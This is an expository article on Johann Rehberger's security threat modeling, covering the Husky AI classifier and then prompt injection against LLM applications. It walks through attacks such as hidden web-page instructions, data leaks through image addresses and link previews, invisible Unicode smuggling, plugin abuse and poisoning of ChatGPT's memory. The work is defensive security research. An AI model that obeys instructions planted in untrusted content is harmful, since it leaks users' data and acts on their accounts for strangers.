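# Johann Rehberger's threat modeling of applications built on large language models

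## Threat modeling basics and Rehberger's 2020 model of an image classifier

Johann Rehberger is a security researcher and red team director who studies how attackers can misuse artificial intelligence software. Since 2023, much of this work has concerned applications built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Rehberger examines these applications much as a security engineer would examine any other program, asking where outsiders can get data into it, which parts that data passes through, and what an attacker could reach along the way. No single document seems to set this out as a named method. Rehberger developed it in blog posts, talks and a 2024 paper, and the earliest full example concerns a home-made program for recognising huskies.

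Rehberger has worked at Microsoft, Uber and Electronic Arts, and has written the blog Embrace The Red since 2018 under the name wunderwuzzi. Their book *Cybersecurity Attacks - Red Team Strategies* came out in April 2020. Red teaming means attacking an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses before a real intruder does.

### Terms

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and what defenses it has. Threat modeling means producing one, ideally while the design is still easy to change. The things worth protecting, such as a customer database or a password, are called assets.

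Threat modeling usually starts with identifying the system's processes, data stores, data flows and the outside parties that interact with it, as in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012). A data flow diagram shows these. The engineer then looks for trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees, such as a stranger's web browser and a company's server. *Threat Modeling*, a set of lecture slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, puts flows across a boundary first among the sources of threats.

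An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses the output. It has processes, stores and flows like any other program, but it also has prompts and often tools. The prompt is all the text that the application sends to the model for one response: the developer's instructions, the user's request and any data the application has retrieved. The system prompt is the part that contains the developer's instructions, which apply whatever the user asks. A tool is a function that the model can call, for instance to read mail, open a web page or run code. In some 2023 products, tools were called "plugins". The husky classifier had no prompts or tools, so it is a simpler example of the procedure.

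### STRIDE

Rehberger uses STRIDE, a set of six threat categories from Microsoft, to turn a diagram into a list of threats. The categories come from Kohnfelder and Garg's *The threats to our products* (1999), a memo for the company's product teams. The memo also distinguishes between threats, vulnerabilities and attacks. A threat is a possible event that would harm the system, a vulnerability is the flaw that makes it possible, and an attack is what someone does to exploit the flaw. A threat can therefore go on the list before anyone has found a flaw that makes it possible.

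Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's teams with their threat models, later published a chart that pairs each category with the property it violates. The teams had once simply brainstormed, and Shostack reported that brainstorming went much better with some structure. The examples below mostly follow the chart.

| Threat | Meaning | Example | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | A fake site passes itself off as microsoft.com | Authentication |
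| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder alters a program file on disk | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | An employee denies having sent an email | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to see it | A list of customers appears on a public website | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Making a system slow or unusable | An attacker crashes a web server | Availability |
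| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without authorization | An ordinary user becomes an administrator | Authorization |

### The Husky AI threat model

Husky AI was a small web service that used a neural network to score how likely an uploaded picture was to show a husky. Rehberger built it to learn how machine learning works and how to attack it, and published the threat model on 6 September 2020. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) had already added AI-specific threats to Microsoft's existing threat modeling practice. The Husky AI series is useful for a different reason, which is that one person built the system, wrote down what could go wrong with it and then tried to cause those failures, all in public.

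Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* starts with a diagram of the components and their connections. Rehberger drew it in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which has an engine for generating threats, according to Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool*. The engine proposed 96 threats for Husky AI. Rehberger thought the list was thorough and liked that it raised issues a person might not think of every time, but he also found it repetitive and noted that engineers often complain about the noise. The tool is optional, since a team can draw the diagram on paper and identify threats in an informal whiteboard session with the engineers.

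Rehberger settled on six main assets:

- the training and validation images
- the public web interface that accepts uploads
- the stored model file
- the Jupyter notebook, an editable document that holds the code for experiments
- the key for Bing's search service, which supplied the images
- the access and keys for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote server

Only the images and the model file are peculiar to machine learning. The rest could belong to almost any web service.

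Rehberger advises teams to try to find at least one threat in each STRIDE category for every asset. Six assets would give at least 36 threats. The exercise is meant to make people consider categories they would otherwise skip, and repudiation is often one of them. Shostack disliked the word, calling it "an awful name" that most people never come across in daily life.

Rehberger's write-up does not fully follow the rule. Its appendix lists nineteen threats, and only the image collection has entries in all six categories. For the web interface, it lists tampering and information disclosure but not denial of service, which is an odd omission for a public server. However, the appendix covers only the most significant threats, so Rehberger may have considered the others and left them out.

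Rehberger chose nine threats from this material to try as attacks. An outsider might use brute force, smarter guessing or changes to an existing picture to find pictures that the model mislabels. Someone with deeper access might read the model file, modify it, or deny having modified it. The last three threats involve the model's surroundings: a poisoned third-party software library, training images altered on disk, and a notebook with a hidden key logger or data stealer.

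Each entry in the appendix has the same fields. Three of them, slightly condensed, look like this:

| Threat | Category | State of mitigation | Red team opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker modifies the stored model file (and denies it) | Tampering, spoofing, denial of service, repudiation | Weak | Tamper with the model by adding a backdoor or retraining it |
| Attacker denies modifying the model file | Repudiation | None | Gain access, retrain the model with a backdoor, and see whether anyone can prove it |
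| Attacker brute-forces images that the model wrongly labels as huskies | Tampering (perturbation) | None; rate limiting would help but is not yet in place | Carry out brute-force attacks and smart fuzzing |

A backdoor here is a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger at will. Fuzzing means feeding a program many odd inputs to see what breaks.

The last column goes beyond a normal design review, which ends with an opinion about each defence, by pairing most of those opinions with an experiment that could prove them wrong. This includes threats that Rehberger counted as dealt with. He marked intercepted image downloads as "Mitigated" because the system uses an encrypted connection and checks the server's identity, but the red team still has to confirm that the code performs the check. Some entries call only for a table-top exercise, in which people talk through an incident, and a few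 have no test because the asset was worth too little. Rehberger recommends keeping all of this in a bug tracker so that people can revisit old decisions.

### Testing the model through its front door

Rehberger followed up seven of the nine threats between September and November 2020. The overview of his *Machine Learning Attack Series* lists no separate post for the other two, the poisoned library and the altered training images, although a May 2024 post on Embrace The Red revisited the Husky AI model file as a supply-chain risk.

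The first test, in Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, appeared three days after the threat model and took very little effort. The model classified a plain white image as a husky, along with 30 to 40 other images of a single solid shade and many images of random pixels. Rehberger retrained the model on such pictures with the label "not a husky" and limited how fast anyone could send requests to the server. The highest score among about 100,000 new random images was then about 30%, well below the 50% needed to count as a husky.

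Those defences lasted four days. In the next post, Embrace The Red describes a search that added noise to the best of ten random images and reached a score of 81%, with few enough requests to work within the rate limit. Another round of training brought the scores below 0.1%. Three days later, Rehberger took a photograph of a plush rabbit, which the model had correctly scored at almost zero, and changed scattered pixels until the model classified it as a husky. Embrace The Red reports that this took 451 queries. Rehberger sent them directly to the model to save time, but reckoned that an attacker could send them through the rate-limited interface within a few hours.

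Rehberger had already written in the threat model that threats and mitigations are "a moving target", and that something mitigated yesterday might not be mitigated today. The week of tests partly supports this. Husky AI was right only about 85% of the time, and Rehberger thought it was somewhat overfitted (too closely tied to its training pictures), so the ease of these attacks is weak evidence about a better classifier. Still, retraining stopped the attacks he had already thought of, and a threat marked "mitigated" stayed mitigated only until someone thought of another attack. Rehberger therefore wants red teams to keep testing after the review is over.

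Rehberger also had trouble placing these attacks in STRIDE. He files them under spoofing in the main text of the threat model, since the attacker tricks the model into taking one thing for another, but under tampering in the appendix. Neither category fits well. In Microsoft's definitions, spoofing involves using another person's login details and tampering involves maliciously modifying data. Someone who uploads a strange picture to a service that invites uploads has stolen no identity and changed nothing that the service stores. Every component runs as coded, yet the answer is wrong. STRIDE's categories cover breaking rules about who may do what, and a model that misjudges a permitted input breaks none of those rules. Shostack's looser wording for spoofing includes impersonating some*thing*, so it could cover a rabbit that passes as a husky, but it gives little help in choosing a defence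 because stronger authentication would not have stopped the white square. By 2024 Rehberger was sorting attacks on LLM applications by their consequences instead.

### Testing what surrounds the model

The threats to the model file fit the old categories easily. Embrace The Red describes a test in which Rehberger retrained the model to label any picture with a purple dot in the corner as a husky. The backdoor worked, but accuracy on the test pictures fell from the mid-80s to 71%, so a routine check against known images would have had a fair chance of catching it. Rehberger recommended such checks. He also had the web server compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with a stored value before loading it, so an intruder would have to alter both the file and the stored value.

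A fingerprint shows that a file has changed but not who changed it, which leaves the threat of repudiation. Embrace The Red covers audit logging as a way to address this. Rehberger set the server to record every access to the model file, copied the file as an intruder might, and found the account, time and command in the log. The records should go quickly to another machine, because an intruder may try to delete them.

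Read access to the model file is the most instructive of the nine because it makes a different threat much easier to carry out. The threat model lists it as an accepted, low risk, since Rehberger would have published the file if not for a limit on upload size. But in the rabbit experiment, a standard optimisation method used a copy of the model to push the rabbit's score to nearly 90% in 40 rounds, with only subtle changes to the picture. The entry does mention that access would open the way to more attacks, but a list sorted by asset makes such links easy to miss. Kohnfelder and Garg had warned in 1999 that one minor break-in can lead to another.

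Embrace The Red describes a direct route to the file, in which an intruder on an engineer's laptop uses the login keys already loaded there to reach the production server. The indirect route is to build a similar model, make pictures that fool it and hope they also fool the original. Rehberger tried this with well-known public models, and his pictures fooled them but not Husky AI.

The notebook threat led to the only finding that mattered outside the project. While working on Husky AI, Rehberger noticed that a Microsoft extension for editing notebooks could run hostile code hidden in them. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2020-16977* (2020), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, an attacker who got someone to open a crafted notebook could run programs with that person's rights. Microsoft rated the flaw important and fixed it. Rehberger (2020), in *CVE 2020-16977*, calls it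 the kind of threat he had in mind during threat modeling. It is hard to tell how much the threat model helped him find the flaw, because he reported it on 25 August, twelve days before publishing the model.

An attacker needs no knowledge of neural networks to use an engineer's login keys or exploit the notebook flaw. Rehberger concluded in the series overview that weak access control and exposed credentials put AI systems at risk, as do attacks specific to machine learning. The same view appears in the announcement of Rehberger's *MLSecOps Podcast*, an April 2023 interview about red teaming and threat modeling. The announcement describes the work as "bridging the gap between traditional security engineering and machine learning". Rehberger later returned to the podcast as a guest host for *Indirect Prompt Injections and Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*. The guest was Kai Greshake, a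 security researcher who had studied how a third party can plant instructions in content that a language model reads for a user.

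## 2023: untrusted text entering and leaving chatbots

Husky AI took pictures as input and kept its instructions in code, whereas a chatbot's model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same prompt. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing instructions into something that the application treats as data, and the model follows them. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) describes prompt injection as "the commingling of trusted and untrusted data".

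Suppose an application summarises documents. It joins the developer's request for a summary to the text of a document and sends the result to the model. If the document contains a request to do something else, the model may do that instead. According to Rehberger, the company Preamble discovered the problem and reported it to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in May 2022. The programmer Simon Willison named it later that year.

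### Routes into the prompt

In *AI Injections*, published on Embrace The Red in early 2023, Rehberger distinguished direct, indirect and cross-context injection. In a direct injection, the user types text meant to reveal or override the developer's instructions. This overlaps with jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its restrictions, but Rehberger noted that most jailbreaks trick the model without prompt injection.

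In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page or a comment that someone else's chatbot will later read, so they don't need to interact with the application themselves. Rehberger demonstrated this by hiding instructions in one-pixel-high text at the top of the post itself, which Microsoft's Bing Chat followed.

Cross-context injection arises when a chatbot conversation continues as the user moves from one site or document to another. Bing Chat could run in a browser sidebar, so text from a hostile page could enter the same conversation as data from a private page. Browsers normally keep sites separate, and a shared conversation removes some of that separation. Rehberger thought this might not be a problem yet but expected plugins to make it one.

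Rehberger credited Kai Greshake's team with the early work on indirect injection. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the concept and tested it on Bing Chat, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and mock applications of their own. They put instructions for Bing Chat in invisible comments on a local web page. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed the same kind of text when it came from a page, often for the rest of the conversation. In a mock email application, the model forwarded the attacker's message to people in the user's address book, as a computer worm would. The results for Copilot were weaker because the injections lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

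### The comparison with SQL injection

Rehberger's early post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a database attack that security engineers have known about since the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input directly into a query, a visitor who types SQL can change what the query does. The comparison holds for the attack because in both cases a program mixes untrusted data with its instructions.

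The comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection does not extend to the fix. A developer can stop SQL injection with a parameterised query, which sets the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. Rehberger, who once worked in Microsoft's SQL Server division, said in a December 2023 talk hosted by the German hacker association CCC that he knew how to prevent SQL injection every time, but not prompt injection (transcript in CCC, 2024).

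In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thanks Rehberger for discussions and explains that a language model has no separate place for data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train the model to give them less weight, but this only makes an attack less likely to work. David C considers comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it can lead engineers to expect a complete fix.

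### Who causes the harm

In his December 2023 talk, *NEW IMPORTANT INSTRUCTIONS*, Rehberger (2023) sorted threats by where the harm comes from. The first two columns below condense his slide, and the third follows from his examples.

| Source of harm | Examples | What needs defending |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Bias, invented facts, a hidden backdoor | Users, and any program that acts on the output |
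| The user | Jailbreaks, printing or overwriting the developer's instructions | The developer's service |
| A third party | Scams, stolen data, forged requests to plugins | The user, and the accounts the application can reach |

One example with a hostile user was a practice chatbot that took restaurant orders. Rehberger told it that a Diet Coke was on sale for nothing, and it produced an order priced at zero. A restaurant could avoid this loss by looking up the price in its own records. It should also keep secrets out of the system prompt, because Rehberger places that prompt inside the same trust boundary as the user's input.

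Neither measure helps when the attacker is a third party. Rehberger hid text in a Google document so that Google's summary feature displayed a fake malware warning and a phone number to call. The attack targeted the reader, so a developer who thinks only about misbehaving users would miss it.

A model can produce unsafe output even when nobody is attacking it at the time. Rehberger pointed out that outsiders rarely know what went into a model's training, so a backdoor could one day make it return almost any sequence of characters. The software that receives the output therefore has to protect against it.

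Users sometimes enter text they did not write. Willison (2023) described an attack by Roman Samoilenko in which a website adds instructions to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor then pastes them into ChatGPT. The user is the victim of this attack, although it looks like a direct injection.

### Model output as untrusted data

In April 2023, Rehberger argued in *Don't blindly trust LLM responses. Threats to chatbots*, published on Embrace The Red, that applications should treat everything a model returns as untrusted. If a stranger's text can steer the model, the stranger may control part of its reply. Rehberger reached his conclusion after building Yolo, an assistant that writes commands for a shell (the program that runs a user's typed commands), and then a bot for the chat platform Discord.

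Rehberger wrote that "integration context matters" because the damage a model's reply can do depends on where the application puts it. In a web page, code in the reply can run in the reader's browser (cross-site scripting). In a database query, the reply can cause an SQL injection. In a shell, it can run as a command on the user's computer. Rehberger said these risks were not new, and they have established remedies. The web page can encode the reply so that the browser displays the code without running it, and parameterised queries prevent SQL injection just as well when the hostile text comes from a model. Developers may be unable to keep hostile instructions from influencing the model, but they can still stop its output from running as a script or changing a query.

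The risks in chat rooms were less familiar. A chatbot's reply there might tag every member at once or contain a command that the chat software carries out. It might also contain a link, as in Rehberger's main example.

### Link previews

Many chat platforms fetch any link that appears in a message so that they can show a preview, a feature known as unfurling. With a Discord bot that reads web pages, data could flow like this:

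1. A user asks the bot about a web page, and the bot adds the page's text to a prompt that already holds the conversation.
2. The page contains a stranger's instructions to summarise the conversation and attach the summary to a web address.
3. The model returns a link with the summary inside it, and the bot posts the link in the room.
4. Discord fetches the link to make a preview.
5. The stranger's server logs the requested address, including the summary.

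The leak requires no click, and Discord's preview feature works as designed. Untrusted data enters in the first step, and private data leaves in the fourth through the preview feature, which the bot's developer did not write. A data flow diagram that ended with the bot's reply would not show the leak. Rehberger also posted links in other chat applications and found requests from Skype, Slack, Telegram, Signal and Microsoft Teams in his server's log. He thought the impact was probably limited as long as no attacker-controlled text entered the chat.

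A Slack app can prevent this leak by turning off link previews with two settings in each message, as Rehberger showed in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Embrace The Red, August 2024). But Slack leaves previews on by default, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) records the same leak in a Slack connector for AI agents.

### Images

Image rendering works much the same way, except that the user's own browser usually makes the request. Many chatbots format replies in Markdown, a simple notation that the application converts into a web page. If a reply contains the address of an image, the browser requests the image at once, sending any data the model has added to the address to the image's server. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, Rehberger says that Samoilenko found this in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and that he himself came across it independently a few days later.

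Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes a test in which text on a web page made the chatbot send out a password from elsewhere on the same page. An advertisement or a reader's comment could have carried that text. Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had a fix. The fix included a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a browser may load material. Microsoft's policy allowed images from only four Bing addresses.

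By 2024, Rehberger had found the flaw in at least eleven products:

- Microsoft's Bing Chat, Azure AI and GitHub Copilot Chat
- Google's Bard, Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab
- OpenAI's ChatGPT
- Anthropic's Claude
- Discord

Rehberger's slides list the status of seven of the affected products in November 2023. Bing Chat, Claude, Azure AI, Vertex AI, Discord and Bard had fixes, and ChatGPT was marked "won't fix". OpenAI had told him that image rendering was a feature and that the company planned no change.

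In the talk he demonstrated this with a custom version of ChatGPT that played noughts and crosses. It had no web access and could not run code, so a user could reasonably think it had no way to send data out. But it asked for an email address and a password, and leaked both through images.

OpenAI began to act in December 2023 by making its web application check with an OpenAI server whether an image's address was safe before loading the image. Willison (2023) found it a bit weird that OpenAI did not simply block all outside images. Rehberger tested the check in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, using 36 addresses that each stood for one letter or digit. Nine passed, which was enough to leak small amounts of text slowly. The iPhone application did not have the check.

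A larger gap lasted well into 2025. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes a domain that the check accepted even though anyone could rent storage there and read the access logs. Rehberger reported the gap in October 2024 and noted further improvements around August 2025. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) says that ChatGPT now automatically loads only addresses that an independent web crawler has already found in public. An address with a user's secret newly added should fail that test.

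In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger welcomed the rule but wrote that "it's not a solved problem". An attacker could still spell out data using a set of already public addresses, and the rule doesn't prevent the injection itself.

### A plugin with the user's authority

Besides leaking data, a plugin could make changes in a user's account. Chat with Code was a ChatGPT plugin that worked on a user's projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger describes a test in which ChatGPT read a web page with hidden instructions and then used the plugin to make all of the user's private projects public.

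GitHub had no reason to refuse the request, since it came with the user's own permission. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that has authority and can be tricked into using it for someone who has none. Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth, a standard way to let one service act for a user on another. He thought these were the most likely to have the problem. OpenAI's rules already required plugins to ask for confirmation before acting, but OpenAI had approved Chat with Code even though it did not do so.

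OpenAI removed the "Chat with Code" plugin after a user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had posted an item to GitHub unprompted, apparently by accident and without an attacker. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, Rehberger adds that read-only access is also risky. A hostile website that forges a request through someone's browser usually cannot see the response, but ChatGPT could read the response and send it out through an image or a link.

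### The proposed defenses

**Least privilege** means giving each component only the access it needs, so that a bot with no need to run commands cannot run a stranger's. David C endorses a stricter version, in which a model that processes text from some party has no more privileges than that party. This would have stopped the Chat with Code attack, but an assistant that had just read a stranger's web page could no longer change the user's files. In the noughts-and-crosses example, displaying an image was also a privilege, so a list of tools is an incomplete list of privileges.

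**Human review** was the default in Yolo, where the user had to approve each command before it ran. The check has to be outside the model. After Rehberger used the automation service Zapier's plugin to steal an email, Zapier added a confirmation step that required authentication, which he praises in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*. Without authentication, an attacker could have had ChatGPT follow the confirmation link itself. Anthropic's fix for Claude also relied on review, making users click before an image loaded, and Rehberger thought it imperfect. People get tired of such requests, and OpenAI warns that frequent alerts can train them to click through without thinking. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a confirmation prompt that displays the data about to be sent, which gives users something to judge.

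The browser enforces a **content security policy** whatever the model returns, but the policy's protection depends on which sources it allows. Google's policy for Bard allowed images from Google's own domains, where Rehberger could run a script that saved the stolen text to a document. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, from 2026, he calls such policies "not a reliable security boundary" in Microsoft's Copilot products, because they varied between host sites and often allowed too much. A browser's policy also can't stop a chat platform's server from fetching a link preview.

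**Testing with simulated responses** replaces the model with a stand-in that sends the application random replies. Rehberger had planned the same kind of fuzzing for Husky AI, but here it tests the software around the model. It suits the problem well because the tester can study the effects of a successful injection without having to find one first. Rehberger claimed only that it might catch some flaws, and gave no results. Random text will rarely form a working link, and a leak does not crash the application, so a useful test would need to include links and commands deliberately and watch for outgoing requests.

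A supervising model would watch the conversation and intervene when something went wrong. Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red that this approach "suffers from the same problems". The supervisor reads the same untrusted text, so an attacker can give it instructions too. Attackers can also evade filters that look for suspicious phrases, since they can word a request in countless ways. A supervisor may still catch clumsy attacks, but in the talk Rehberger did not count either measure as real security. He was more hopeful about isolation, where one model reads the untrusted text and a separate one controls the tools, an idea he took from Willison.

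## 2024: sorting the consequences of prompt injection

By the end of 2024, Rehberger had reported flaws in LLM applications from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. *Trust No AI*, published that December, sorts these flaws by whether the victim loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Security engineers call these properties the CIA triad and treat them as the minimum that a security policy should protect. They correspond to information disclosure, tampering and denial of service, three of STRIDE's six categories.

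| Property | Meaning | Scenarios in the paper | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Private information stays secret | 8 | An image request carries chat text to a stranger's server |
| Integrity | Nobody improperly changes information | 5 | A document summary displays a scammer's phone number |
| Availability | The system is ready when people need it | 3 | A chatbot refuses to answer any question |

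### Scenarios and mitigations

The simplest confidentiality scenario involves no third party. Some developers put sensitive information in the system prompt because they assume that users cannot see it. But the system prompt lies within the same trust boundary as the user's input, and users can often get the model to repeat it. To teach that a system prompt cannot keep information secret from users, Rehberger recommends Gandalf, a game by the company Lakera in which players try to get a model to reveal a secret.

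Most of the other confidentiality scenarios require a way to send data out of the application, such as an image, a link preview or a plugin. Rehberger advises developers not to display links or images from untrusted sites, and not to let the model call sensitive tools automatically. He counts even read-only tools as sensitive, since they can bring private data into the prompt. Amazon fixed a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links. OpenAI's replacement for plugins lets a developer mark an action as consequential, so that ChatGPT asks the user before performing it.

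Rehberger classes instructions that take effect only for a chosen reader as a threat to integrity. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has access to the user's name and job title, so an email could mislead the chief executive but look harmless to everyone else, including an engineer testing it from an ordinary account.

Vendors mostly respond to losses of integrity with a notice that AI makes mistakes. This is a weak defence against an attacker, because the same notice appears whether the output is a correct summary or a planted phone number. Rehberger reported the phone number attack in June 2023, and Google had still not resolved it when the paper came out. Besides output encoding, he suggests citing sources and highlighting text that the model has copied unchanged.

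The availability scenarios include a tool that returns instructions to call the same tool again. Rehberger had tried this on ChatGPT in 2023 and described it in *LLM Apps* under the name wunderwuzzi23. The chatbot entered a loop but stopped after ten calls. In the post, he wrote only that there "seems to be" such a limit, based on a few attempts. In the paper, he states the limit as a fact and credits OpenAI with having considered the threat. ChatGPT's users paid a fixed subscription and could press a stop button, so a loop could do them little harm, but an automated service that reads untrusted data with nobody watching could run up a large bill. Rehberger recommends limits on running time, output length and the number of requests, and asks designers to consider recursion wherever a model can call tools.

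The three groups overlap. Chat with Code changed the settings of a user's projects, which is a loss of integrity, but Rehberger files it under confidentiality because the change exposed private code. The triad also has no category for repudiation, which STRIDE would prompt a reviewer to consider. GitHub received the request to change the settings with the user's own permission, so a log that recorded only the account would make the victim appear responsible.

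### The Microsoft 365 Copilot case

The paper gives most scenarios only a paragraph or two, so the data flows are easier to follow in the blog posts behind them. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes a flaw that let an outsider obtain a user's emails. As a threat model, it looks like this:

| Element | In this case | Control that could break the step |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | An email or shared document from an outsider | No complete fix for prompt injection exists |
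| Boundary crossed | The outsider's text joins the user's request in the prompt | Stop automatic tool calls once untrusted text is in the conversation |
| Tool reached | Search of the user's emails and documents, without approval | Ask the user to approve the search and show what it will fetch |
| Output channel | A clickable link that contains the retrieved data in invisible characters | Remove invisible characters, and ideally do not display links |
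| User's part | Asks Copilot about the message, then clicks the link | Show the data in the link before opening it |

The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode includes a set of tag characters that correspond to ordinary letters but do not appear on screen. Rehberger calls hiding data with these characters "ASCII smuggling".

Removing the tags would hardly affect ordinary users, but an attacker could still put readable data in a link and hope that nobody noticed. Requiring approval for each search would protect users more, but it would interrupt one of Copilot's main uses, searching a user's mail.

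Rehberger reported the invisible characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. On 10 February he demonstrated the whole attack chain by extracting sales figures, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. A reviewer who rates each flaw separately can underrate all of them. An attacker cannot steal data with invisible text alone, and read access to Husky AI's model file did little harm until someone used the file to craft a better attack.

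By July, the attack no longer worked. Embrace The Red reports that Copilot had stopped displaying links, but Microsoft did not answer Rehberger's request for details of the fix. Injection was still possible, and other researchers later found other ways to get data out of Copilot. Windows Central's *A critical Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility* describes SearchLeak, in which Copilot put data from a user's emails into an image address and sent it out through Bing. A control that depended on the user would not have stopped EchoLeak, another Copilot flaw, which needed no click according to *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection by Damianakis and Psounis (2026).

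### Long-term memory

The Copilot attack affected one conversation. ChatGPT's long-term memory, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, let an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. The model can call a tool that saves facts about the user, and the application adds those facts to the prompt in later conversations.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes tests of three ways a stranger's text might reach ChatGPT's memory tool. Text in a Google document or an uploaded image could create false memories. Text on a web page failed at first and later worked only some of the time. Rehberger concluded that OpenAI was relying on the model to refuse, because a firm block on the tool after browsing would have stopped every such attempt.

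Memory is therefore both an asset and an entry point in the threat model. It is an asset because it holds personal details that an attacker could falsify or delete, and an entry point because its contents go into future prompts even if the user never reopens the hostile document. A reviewer who examines one conversation at a time would miss the path from the document to the memory store and then to a later chat.

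OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report as a "model safety issue" and not a security vulnerability. The next month he sent a demonstration that combined ChatGPT's memory feature with an older flaw that leaked data through image addresses. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a web page could plant a memory that made ChatGPT send out its replies and everything the user typed from then on. The attack worked in the Mac application, which lacked the check on image addresses that OpenAI had added to the web version. The image flaw alone had leaked data from one conversation, and memory extended the leak to all later ones.

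OpenAI fixed the Mac application in September 2024. The fix closed the output channel, but web pages and documents could still write memories, which allowed an attack on availability. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes a planted memory that made ChatGPT refuse every question, in every new chat, until the user deleted it.

Rehberger recommends requiring confirmation for dangerous operations, such as deleting all memories, and limiting how many memories the model can save at once, since he had added dozens in one go. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" notice, but only after the change.

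OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT now draws on past chats as well as saved memories. Willison reports Rehberger's finding that ChatGPT does this by keeping a detailed summary of earlier conversations and adding it to the system prompt. A threat model that covered only the saved memories would miss this summary. Google's Gemini restricted sensitive tools while handling untrusted data, but OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that Rehberger got around the restriction and planted lasting memories.

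Damianakis and Psounis summarise how AI companies' documents rank the authority of the text that a model reads. Automatically extracted memory has no authority, the same as a web page. That ranking suits an entry point for prompt injection, but it only describes how the model should behave, and Rehberger's attacks worked because the model did not follow it.

### Other ways to threat model an LLM application

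The triad helps a reviewer judge the consequences of a successful injection. It is less useful for finding the path an injection could take through a new design, which was the purpose of *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a 2023 threat model by the security consultant GTKlondike. GTKlondike started with a data flow diagram in which three trust boundaries separate the model from outside sources of text, the functions it can call, and private data, then applied STRIDE at each boundary and listed seven vulnerabilities.

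This approach draws attention to permissions. A language model has no concept of authorization, so the database has to decide who may read a document. The list also includes users who type trade secrets or medical details into another company's chatbot, a leak that needs no attacker and does not appear among Rehberger's scenarios. GTKlondike excluded denial of service by assumption, so the analysis would not cover the tool loop. The diagram also puts users and websites on the same side of a boundary, which makes it easy to overlook attacks on the user. In the Copilot case, a permission check on the mailbox would probably have passed, because Copilot was searching on behalf of the mailbox's owner.

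In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) were more concerned with threat models going out of date. They proposed a tool in which a language model drafts the threat model from design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models. The tool would check the draft's quality and produce a new one whenever the team added a component. ChatGPT's memory shows why this could help, since adding this feature made a known leak much worse. The proposal offered little evidence. In an early trial, ChatGPT responded to a description of a simple application by asking which threat list it should use.

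Shostack, who had earlier charted the STRIDE categories, published an equivalent for language models in July 2026. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, lists eight threats:

- prompt injection
- hallucination, or output at odds with facts or common sense
- anthropomorphization, or treating the model as a person
- answers that nobody can explain
- training problems, including poisoned data
- over-reliance on the model
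- missing security engineering
- biases

Several of these can happen without an attacker. A company that relies too heavily on a biased model to screen job applications could break the law, and it may have to explain why the model preferred one candidate. A reviewer using Rehberger's triad would rarely find either problem. GTKlondike had deliberately excluded hallucination, as a known limitation to plan around, and bias, as a matter for whoever trains the model.

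Shostack intends the list to prompt discussion, not to categorize threats, which avoids the trouble Rehberger had in placing the rabbit picture under STRIDE. The list covers only the parts of a system that involve a language model and leaves the rest to methods such as STRIDE. It omits mitigations because they change faster than the threats. A team using it on Copilot would consider prompt injection at once, and Shostack also has them ask where the model's information could end up. They would still need Rehberger's scenarios, or similar ones, to know that a link can carry invisible data.

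### Evidence that threat modeling finds flaws

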